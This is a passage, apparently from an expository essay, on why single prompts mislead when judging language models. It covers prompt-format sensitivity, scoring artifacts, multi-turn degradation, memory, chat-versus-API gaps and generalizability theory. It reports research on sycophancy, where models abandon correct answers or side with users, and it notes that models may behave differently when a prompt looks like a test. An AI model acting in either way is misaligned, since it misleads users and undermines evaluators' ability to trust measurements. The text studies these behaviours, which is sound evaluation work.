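Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of the prompts. A prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separate them with two vertical bars. An equivalent version could put the labels in capitals, replace the colon with a dash or start a new line. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst scores on each task. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5, tested on more formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

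Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the words. They collected about 5,000 paraphrases of instructions for a wide range of tasks and tested 20 models. Consider these two requests:

- Write a word that excludes the letter "l".
- Write a word that lacks the letter "l".

Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in their instructions, a change that would make no difference to what a person did. The average performance of one small model, Flan-T5-large, fell by 28%, while that of the larger Flan-T5-XL rose by 46%.

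The same edit harmed one model and helped the other, so "lacks" can't simply be the clearer word. Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another. A researcher who compares two models with a single prompt may therefore be measuring which one the prompt happens to suit. Mizrahi and colleagues automatically generated paraphrases for 25 tasks. For 15 of those tasks, they could find two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

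#### Was the scoring at fault?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its next token, without letting it write anything. If the prompt's layout makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", those probabilities may not reflect the option it would have chosen. Written answers can be mismarked too. For example, a scorer that looks for the exact words "New York City" would mark "Queens, New York" wrong.

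The researchers tested seven models on six collections of questions, using 12 versions of the instructions. They marked most of the answers in two ways, once with an older method and once by having another model decide whether each answer matched the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's scores under the older method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model did the marking, the average score was about 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. The models' ranking also changed much less with the instructions. On a set of mathematics problems, where the older method already accepted equal expressions written differently, scores varied similarly little under both methods.

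This is strong evidence that crude scoring can create large differences unrelated to what a model knows. The criticism applies to both earlier studies, since Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks. But Hua and colleagues did not rescore those experiments, and they tested mostly newer models, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point gap was due to scoring.

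Scoring may not explain everything that Mizrahi and colleagues found. They marked the ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, with a script made for those tasks rather than by exact matching. Yet the rankings of the models differed most between wordings on these tasks. The script could also have missed some correct answers, though this is less likely than with exact matching.

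Hua and colleagues also found that individual answers can change even when average scores stay steady. They had people mark a sample of replies to each question under all 12 versions of the instructions. The replies were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The remaining questions got both right and wrong answers depending on the instructions.

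A model's average score can stay the same when its individual answers change, because the changes can cancel out. If a model gets questions 1 to 90 of a 100-question test right under one wording and questions 6 to 95 right under another, it scores 90% both times, but ten of its answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A company choosing between models may care only about the average, but someone who asks about a single joke or patient sees one answer, which may be one of those that change.

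#### Newer models

There is less research on recent models, and it is harder to interpret. In Haase and colleagues' experiment, the choice of prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality but only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas. The first figure may partly reflect differences in what the prompts asked for, since five of the ten did more than rephrase the request. One gave an example. Another told the model to be a highly creative person, a persona prompt like the one that helped GPT-4.5 pass as human. More original answers to that prompt would show that the model followed the instruction, rather than that it was sensitive to wording.

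Another four prompts made small changes, such as a paraphrase, a different order or some spelling mistakes. These are the prompts that would reveal dependence on surface form, but the 36.4% combines them with the others, so we can't tell from it how much small changes matter.

Changing the form of a question can also change what it tests. *EduArt* (2026) tested models on art history and found that some scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions but below 25% when they had to complete a text. Some scored below 10% when they had to find errors in one. Similarly, a student who can pick the right painter from four names may not be able to recall the name unaided. These gaps are much larger than those Hua and colleagues found with better scoring, but they are between different tasks, so they are not evidence that rewording a question changes a model's answers. They do show that a user can conclude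 little from a model's success with one form of question.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model understands that the fairy-tale joke fails if the dragon becomes a wyvern. She words the question two ways, so that the correct answer is no to the first version and yes to the second. A model that tends to say yes will get only one of them right. She asks each version ten times, in fresh sessions, and has a simple program mark the answers. The table shows invented results for three models.

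| Model | "Does the joke still work?" | "Has the change spoiled the joke?" | What she finds when she reads the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 right | 7 of 10 right | Good explanations, with a few mistakes |
| B | 1 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right | "Yes" nearly every time |
| C | 2 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right | Right every time, but its replies to the first question often begin "It doesn't", and the program looks for "No" |

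With only one run of each question, she could not have separated A from B. A model that is right 80% of the time on the first question and 70% on the second will get one right and the other wrong in

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

or 38% of such pairs. She would probably have blamed the wording. Ten runs of each make the difference clear. If the wording made no difference, a split as lopsided as B's would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

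Model A's mistakes look like slips, which are compatible with understanding, since people make them too. But they might instead come from several internal mechanisms of uneven quality, as Queloz and Beckmann describe, with sampling determining which one shapes the reply. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right. The difference matters little to a user who needs a correct answer today, because she will get a wrong one about a quarter of the time either way.

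Model B's score on the second question is no evidence that it understands the joke, because its answers depend on how she asks, and a habit of saying yes explains all but one of them. B might still have the ability, with the habit overriding it. To find out, she could ask B to choose between the dragon and wyvern versions, so that saying yes would not help.

Before blaming a model for a change in its answers, an assessor should also check that the two questions mean the same thing. "Why is this funny?" and "Is this funny?", for example, are different questions. People's answers to surveys also shift with such differences in wording, so a similar shift in a model's answers is not by itself a sign that it fails to understand.

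The user reads Model C's replies and discovers that the marking program made all the mistakes. More runs marked by the same program would only have made her more confident in the wrong conclusion.

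## How do earlier messages, memory and the setting change what a model shows?

Asking a question in ten fresh sessions shows how a model answers it without any history. But most people judge a chatbot mid-conversation, after telling it a good deal about what they think.

Suppose a chatbot has explained the dragon joke to two users. The first writes that chatbots only repeat what they have read, then asks, "Do you really get the joke?" The chatbot answers that it doesn't get it the way a person would and has only recognised a common pattern in puns. The second user writes that the explanation was funnier than the joke, then asks the identical question. The chatbot answers that it does get it, and that it especially likes how the sentence makes fun of the stories it describes. These replies are invented, but a single model could produce both, and each would seem to confirm what the user already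 believed.

The software samples the model's reply to message number $t$ from

$$P(r_t \mid s, m, u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $s$ is the company's instructions, $m$ is any notes from a memory feature, the $u$'s are the user's messages and the $r$'s are the model's replies. Each $u$ influences the replies that come after it, so by the tenth message the user has helped to produce the evidence, as Dawkins did when he told Claudius what Claudia had said. The formula also includes the model's own earlier replies, which can distort the evidence as much as a leading question can.

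### Tasks given piece by piece

People rarely state everything they need in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts models' performance. They split tasks from existing tests into pieces. One was a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the other details later.

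Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt, so the total grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 in 5 hours. A model that responds before it is told about the melting will probably answer 3 hours, and that answer stays in its context while it processes the rest of the problem.

The experiment had three conditions:

- the original task in a single message;
- all the pieces in a single message, as a list;
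- at most one piece per message, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and ran each task ten times in each condition. Models scored on average 39% lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received the original task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 90% to 64% on the maths problems. Scores fell even though models could make several attempts in a conversation, which ended as soon as they gave a right answer. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the task had lost little information and most of the drop came from spreading it over several messages.

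For each task, they also separated how well a model could do from how much its results varied. If $S$ is the set of scores from the ten runs, then

$$\text{aptitude} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. With the pieces spread out, a model's good and bad runs on the same task were about 50 points apart. Lowering the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points.

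So a user who sees a model get the snowball problem wrong and decides that it can't do the arithmetic will often be mistaken. *Found in Conversation* (2026) offers some support for this, because its training method recovered 75–100% of the loss on the maths problems. However, the training may have taught the models something new, such as waiting for missing information. Laban and colleagues compared the models only with themselves, and a person who got Jay's problem in instalments might also cling to a first answer.

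#### Do newer models still get lost?

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Before giving the study an award, the committee of a major machine learning conference discussed the models' age and judged that the study's conclusions still applied to the best models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Later experiments mostly support these conclusions, though the losses look smaller.

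In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19. These point losses can't be compared directly with the original 39%, which is a relative loss. GPT-4o also lost less in this experiment than in the original study, where it lost about 28 points. Comparing Luna with GPT-4o within the newer experiment is therefore fairer, and suggests a modest improvement. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a similar result from Laban's own team, whose update found a loss of 33% for models from GPT-5 onward.

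In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested models on questions that require linking several facts. Without access to documents, ten models lost 4.0 of 23.0 points (17%) when the questions were split across messages. They already lost 2.5 of those points when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording accounted for more of the loss here than the conversation did. With access to documents, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.7, though Gemma's results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

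In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. This may be because patients' follow-up questions are harder to answer than their opening ones. Still, a doctor who tested a model with one clear question would overestimate how well it answers the next.

#### The model's own words

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the problem comes from a model's own earlier replies. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

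Some of these answers would have changed on any rerun. But if the replacement made no difference, about as many answers should have changed from failure to success as from success to failure. The surplus of 108 successes, about 6 percentage points across all 1,924 conversations, is therefore the evidence that the replacement helped. The shorter context does not explain this gain, because in a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies helped just as much.

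A model's earlier replies can mislead it on some tasks and help it on others. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower without them, and the models as a group did worse on code, perhaps because they needed their earlier work.

### "Are you sure?"

Many users test an answer by challenging it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17%. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4–11% of answers, but when the user asserted something false, 13–27.5% of judgements went from right to wrong. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy".

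*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenging models' answers to short factual questions without giving an argument made the models abandon correct answers but did not fix wrong ones. Such a challenge would be a useful check if models mostly dropped wrong answers instead.

A change of answer can mislead even when the model is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When the user asks whether it is sure, it changes 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It has then changed 8 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so a user who assumes that every changed answer was wrong will be mistaken in 8 of 14 cases.

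How a model responds to being questioned should depend on how certain it was of its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested this on older, freely available models. When asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been least certain of. Among the one-fifth of correct answers they had been most certain of, they gave up between 6% and 52%, depending on the model.

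Models were also more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer after giving their own. When the user's first message included "I think the answer is X", with a wrong X, models followed it on 12–52% of questions they could otherwise answer. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, the figure was 61–100%. Some models gave up firm answers about as often as shaky ones, which looks like compliance, since someone weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less easily.

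An argument persuades models more than a bare opinion does. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of adding wrong suggestions to exercises. Two of them lowered performance by 11% and 7%. The third, a wrong justification written by another model, lowered it by 34%. People also give way to plausible arguments, and doing so is weaker evidence against understanding than giving way to a user's disapproval.

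The newest models are better at resisting a user's false claims, though unevenly. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct work on an engineering problem, along with the student's claim that it was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. Failures are clearest on problems the model had already solved itself. Gemini 4 Argon rejected correct solutions to only 1.6% of those problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 25.5%. A model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted whether it would resist the false claim.

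A user who doubts an answer will learn more by starting two new sessions than by challenging the model in the same conversation. She can say in one session that she thinks the wyvern joke works and in the other that it doesn't. If the model agrees with her both times, she knows it was following her opinion.

### When a new session is not new

Some chatbots save notes about their users, and these can carry one conversation's influence into the next. Suppose that after the admiring conversation about the dragon joke, the software saves a note that this user enjoys the chatbot's sense of humour. Her next ten sessions all start with that note in the context. These sessions aren't ten independent tests, because the same note can affect the replies in all of them.

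Statisticians have a formula for what such repetitions are worth. If the results of any two of $k$ sessions have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent sessions. With ten sessions and an invented correlation of 0.3, this comes to $10/3.7 \approx 2.7$. Running more sessions hardly helps, because the number can never exceed $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. To find out how the model behaves with other people, she would have to remove the note or use other people's accounts.

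Stored information appears to affect a model's replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that sent identical prompts to models with no stored information and through real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions. The replies differed, and the researchers attributed this to personalisation.

For their own experiment, Wang and colleagues went to some lengths to get clean sessions. An ordinary user can copy most of what they did:

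1. Use a new account, or switch off memory, chat history and any personal instructions.
2. Open the chatbot in a browser profile with no cookies or saved data.
3. Turn off web search and other tools, unless they are part of what is being tested.
4. Start a new chat for every question and paste in exactly the same wording.

The company may still adapt replies using signals that outsiders can't see. A user can detect some of this by mentioning in one session that she has a tortoise called Gerald, then asking for her pet's name in a later session. If the reply is Gerald, the sessions are connected. If it isn't, they may still be connected in a way this test doesn't detect.

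Starting a new conversation also helps when a long one has gone wrong. Laban and colleagues had a simulated user end the divided tasks by restating every piece in one last message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, but it scored 91 when given the same list in a new session, without its earlier attempts in the context. The Decoder reports the researchers' advice to have the model summarise the user's requests and to start a new chat with the summary. This is sensible for getting work done but a bad way to get a second opinion, because a model that misunderstood the first conversation may include the misunderstanding in its summary.

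### The chat window and the API

Even a clean session takes place inside a product. Researchers usually test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model, but most people use the chatbot's website or app. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the questions from nine tests both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, running every question five times.

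Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Wang and colleagues also measured test-retest agreement, which is the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a model is right in $c$ of five runs, the agreement for that question is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{2} + \binom{5-c}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}}$$

Agreement is the fraction of the ten possible pairs of runs that agree. Five right answers out of five give 1, four give 0.6 and three give 0.4. Five wrong answers also give 1, so a model that is consistently wrong scores as high as one that is consistently right. Agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat window.

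These averages hide large differences:

| Model and test | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, chat | Agreement, API | Agreement, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 75.0% | 95.9% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, WinoGrande | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, factual knowledge | 63.2% | 61.5% | 88.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 91.3% | 96.2% | 94.8% |

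WinoGrande is a collection of pronoun problems developed from Levesque's schemas. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored much higher on it through the API than in the chat window, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same either way. In the chat window, Gemini was almost as accurate as through the API, but the questions it got right varied more from run to run.

The 19-point gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking varied a lot across the five runs. Its standard error was 4.9 points, at least twice that of any other gap in the study. Some runs must have gone much worse than others, and a user who got a good one would not have seen the problem.

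The chat window also made models more agreeable. One test uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs each post with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer of both versions in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the chat window, so testing only through the API would have missed about half of this sycophancy.

Nobody outside the companies knows what causes these gaps. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their API requests, agreement fell close to the level of the chat window, but the accuracy gap barely changed. Changing the temperature did not significantly change accuracy either. The companies may also run different versions of a model under one name, which the researchers could not check. A doctor who uses the chat window therefore needs results from tests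 run there, regardless of the published scores.

### When a question looks like a test

Test prompts are often recognisable, because few people outside a laboratory send a chatbot a question with ten lettered options or a story about a boy whose chocolate has been moved. This style is part of the context, so it can influence a reply just as a user's opinion can. If a model has learned to answer more carefully when a prompt looks like an exam, its score will overstate how well it answers ordinary users. A model could also do worse on a test, for example by looking for a trick in a plain question.

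Repeating the test will not reveal the problem, because every repetition also looks like a test. An assessor can rewrite some of the questions as ordinary messages, as untidy as real requests, and compare the results. The assessor can also vary what the model is told about its audience, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does to test agreement with the user. If a model agrees with a false claim only to please the user, it should respond differently when told the user won't see the answer.

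### What a model says about its own understanding

The two users who asked whether the chatbot really got the joke wanted a self-report. It's reasonable to ask a person for one, even though people often overrate their understanding, but a model's answer depends heavily on its training and on how the user frames the question. A company can train a model to say that it understands, or that it only predicts text, without changing how well it handles puns.

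Self-reports can still be very consistent. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Most models repeated their answers so closely that the researchers could identify a model from its responses. But the language changed what the models reported and whether they answered. Kimi-K2 gave no usable answer to 34% of the items in English and 6% in Chinese. Shao and colleagues interpret the results as response habits and do not claim that the models have personalities.

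The questionnaires dealt mainly with personality, moral views and social attitudes, but the same caution applies to claims of understanding. A model that says "I understand" in ten sessions out of ten is consistent, but its statement isn't evidence of understanding if a model without understanding would be just as likely to say it. The same is true of denials, so LaMDA's "no" to the *Washington Post* reporter was no better as evidence than its "yes" to Lemoine.

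A more specific self-report can be useful because someone can check it. A user could show the chatbot twenty new puns, ask it to predict which ones it will explain badly, and then have it explain each one in a separate session. If the explanations fail where it predicted, its reports provide some information about its abilities. Researchers did a similar check on Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, and found that the account didn't match what had happened inside the model.

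## How many sessions, prompts and tasks does a sound judgement need?

After asking 53 models about the car wash, Wunderlich asked each of them the same question, in the same words, in ten more sessions. He could instead have asked ten different questions, or one question in ten wordings. These plans take about equally long, but an assessor learns different amounts from them. The assessor can work out the difference with generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams and other tests.

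Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan published a textbook on it in 2001. Brennan also wrote a teaching module that uses a writing test as its example. A student's mark depends on how well she writes, but also on which topic she got and who marked her essay. In the theory, the topic and the marker are called "facets", meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different. For a language model, the main facets are the task, the wording of the prompt and the run.

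### Splitting up the variation

Suppose that several models answer the same questions about jokes. Their scores will differ for several reasons:

- Some models are better at such questions overall (model variance).
- A wording may suit one model better than another, as "lacks" and "excludes" did in Mizrahi and colleagues' tests (model-by-prompt variance).
- One model may do better on puns and another on irony (model-by-task variance).
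- The same model may answer the same prompt differently in another run (residual variance).

A hard task that lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect a comparison between models, because their ranking stays the same. Task difficulty does matter when measuring how good one model is, since an easy set of tasks would raise its score.

For comparing models, the generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between them:

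$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_p n_t n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the model variance, $\sigma^2_{mp}$ the model-by-prompt variance, $\sigma^2_{mt}$ the model-by-task variance and $\sigma^2_e$ the residual variance. Every model does $n_t$ tasks in $n_p$ wordings, with $n_r$ runs of each combination. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.8 as good enough. The formula sets the three-way interaction to zero, so it ignores the possibility that one wording of one task suits one model.

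The table shows what different plans would achieve with invented variances of 4 for the model, 2 for model-by-prompt, 6 for model-by-task and 12 for the residual.

| Sessions with each model | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 4 / (4 + 2 + 6 + 12) = 4/24 | 0.17 |
| 100 runs of one prompt on one task | 4 / (4 + 2 + 6 + 0.12) = 4/12.12 | 0.33 |
| 5 prompts, 10 tasks, 2 runs of each | 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.12) = 4/5.12 | 0.78 |
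| 5 prompts, 20 tasks, 1 run of each | 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.12) = 4/4.82 | 0.83 |

Running one prompt a hundred times removes nearly all the residual variance, but the assessor still cannot tell whether that prompt and that task happened to suit one of the models. Even a million runs would leave the coefficient at 0.33. In this example, the same hundred sessions are more than twice as useful when the assessor spreads them over different wordings and tasks.

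Adding tasks while keeping a single wording also has a limit, which here is 4/6, or 0.67. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports this problem in a measure of how a model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use. The models' ranking changed with the prompt, so the comparison could be repaired by averaging over more prompts but not over more test items.

A high reliability coefficient for the average of many sessions does not make any single reply more dependable. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models repeatedly rate call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the customer's state. Only 31 measures met the study's criteria for reliability, but some measures that were too unstable to judge one customer were still useful as averages.

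### When variety buys little

Some assessors don't need to generalise. A bank may want a model for one job, such as sorting customers' messages by topic, and may always use the same prompt. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes a facet as fixed when there is no need to generalise beyond the conditions tested. If a model does well because this prompt and this task suit it, the bank is glad of it, so those variances move to the top of the fraction. A hundred runs of the one prompt then give

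$$\frac{4 + 2 + 6}{12.12} \approx 0.99$$

where they gave 0.33 before. The replies are the same, but they are excellent evidence about which model suits the bank's job and poor evidence about which is better in general. *Beyond classical metrics*, which applies the theory to recordings of brain activity, makes the general point that reliability always depends on the range of conditions a researcher wants to generalise to.

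Variety also adds little if different models respond similarly to changes in task and wording. With a model-by-prompt variance of 0.1 and a model-by-task variance of 0.2, a hundred runs of one prompt would already give 0.90, and spreading the runs out as before would raise this only to 0.96. Someone who has to write every new task herself might reasonably decide that the gain isn't worth the work.

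Rewording a prompt helps only if the request stays the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires paraphrases to keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and marking method constant. He tried five wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. One left out the request to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before giving one. With that wording excluded, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

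#### Where the variances come from

An assessor won't know the variances in advance and has to estimate them from a pilot in which every model does every task in every wording, preferably twice. If a model scores 6 and then 10 on the same prompt, half the squared difference, $(10-6)^2/2 = 8$, is a rough estimate of the residual variance, and averaging over many such pairs improves it. The assessor can then estimate the model-by-task variance from how much the gaps between models change from one task to the next, after allowing for the residual variance.

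These estimates can be very imprecise when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety tests, each with four versions of the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools. The coefficient was 0.25, but its 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.88, which covers most of the possible range. The combination of model and test accounted for about 59% of the variance, which suggests that the models ranked differently on different tests.

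Chance can also make a facet look important when it isn't. To guard against this, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) ran its calculations on artificial data in which the choice of measuring method made no difference. An estimate from real data is evidence that a facet matters only if it is clearly larger than the estimates from the artificial data.

### How much repeated runs can buy

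In June 2026, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the limit on repetition for programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems, with two prompts and five runs of each, and an automatic judge tested every program. For a model that attempts $N$ problems $R$ times each, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

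where $\sigma_b^2$ is how much its success rate varies between problems and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Repetition shrinks only the second term. With unlimited runs, the variance falls by a factor of $1 + \mu_w/\sigma_b^2$, which was 1.34 for the median model. The confidence interval therefore narrows by at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.34}} \approx 14\%$$

and the model whose runs varied most could gain only 23%. Four times as many problems would halve the interval.

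Repetition helped so little because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and replies would vary more at a higher one, so repetition would then help more. They estimate that repetition also becomes worthwhile when a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 extra runs. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs, mainly to find out how much the runs differ, and then spending the remaining budget on new problems.

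#### When another model does the marking

Researchers often use one language model to judge the replies of others, so the judge is a facet too. Messing found in April 2026 that the usual standard errors in his applications to safety and political ideology were 53–70% smaller than they should have been, because they left out how much the result would change with another judge or prompt.

More data can make this problem worse. Messing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies, and had models judge the same pairs. A 95% interval should contain the average result across all his judges and prompts 95% of the time. Intervals based on one judge, one prompt and 2,000 matches did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around that one judge's result.

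The most useful thing to vary depended on the test. In the safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and the prompt's wording for less than 0.5%. Differences in how judges responded to the wording accounted for another 12.4%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%. Increasing to five prompts and eight runs cost about 13 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, most of the variance came from the questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions and then on new wordings.

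In September 2026, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this means for comparing models. With a single judge, the coefficient can never exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

however many questions the models answer. Here $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between the systems being compared, and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is how far judges disagree about which systems are better. Anand had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the limit was 0.60. Each extra judge raises it, and the formula gives 0.75 for two. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would have taken 25 judges, or five if Anand counted only the six current models in the panel and left out judges such as a deliberately weak one.

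The limit rose to 0.99 when Anand asked judges which of two replies was better instead of asking for a score, which makes one judge enough. This figure comes from only 11 systems, but even the bottom of its interval, 0.93, is well above 0.60. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so an assessor has to show every pair in both orders.

#### Why there is no standard number of runs

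There is no single right number of times to repeat a question, for reasons explained in the corrected analysis for *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), from September. The paper originally gave one number for audits of the brands that chatbots recommend, but Żatuchin withdrew it in a correction that year because it came from artificial data.

Żatuchin first looked at 250 different questions, which three models had each answered five times, and counted the brands in each answer. One run was enough to tell the questions apart, with a coefficient of 0.84. He then looked at Gemini's answers to five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts. Five runs gave a coefficient of only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. If $\sigma^2_c$ is the variance between questions, the number of runs needed for a coefficient of 0.8 is

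$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_c}$$

For the 250 questions this is $4 \times 0.080 / 0.414 \approx 0.8$, so one run is enough. For the gift question it is 56, but the data are consistent with anything from 19 runs being enough to no finite number being enough.

A low coefficient can mean that the things being compared are alike, as it did for Gemini on Valentine's Day. The residual variance was almost the same in both cases, 0.080 and 0.082, so Gemini was hardly more erratic about Valentine's Day. The variance between questions fell from 0.414 to 0.006 because the five versions drew nearly the same number of brands, which left little difference to detect.

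Detecting a difference between two prompts takes more runs than telling 250 questions apart. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs of each prompt detected a large difference at most 23% of the time, and it took 15 to 25 runs to reach 80%. He works for a company that sells a product based on the method, and the 250 questions and the gift question come from his group's studies. The rule follows from the formula for the coefficient, so an assessor can apply it to her own pilot without relying on his data.

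### A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing

All these calculations are about reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 replies twice and gave exactly the same scores both times. Its reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000, as it would have been for any judge that repeated its scores exactly, however bad those scores were.

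In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (October 2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested whether reliable scores also predict what models do. They gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. Reliability was moderate. Most models answered rephrased questions about as consistently as 150 Americans did. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency far more, and one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

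The scores also seemed consistent with each other, since models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism, as people do (a correlation of 0.47). Jung and colleagues then gave the models ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores had at best a weak positive correlation with what the models did, and for sexism and racism the correlation was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it emphasised warmth and generosity in its letters for women, a stereotype that can hurt an applicant for a senior job.

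One likely reason is that a blunt question about women or Black people triggers a model's training to avoid offensive opinions, while a request for a letter doesn't. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each trait, and counting stereotyped words is a debatable measure of sexism. Still, repeating the questionnaire would only have given a more precise estimate of Gemini's low score.

Their study was not about understanding, but someone who asks a chatbot in fifty sessions to define a pun has the same problem, because a model can define a concept and still fail to use it.

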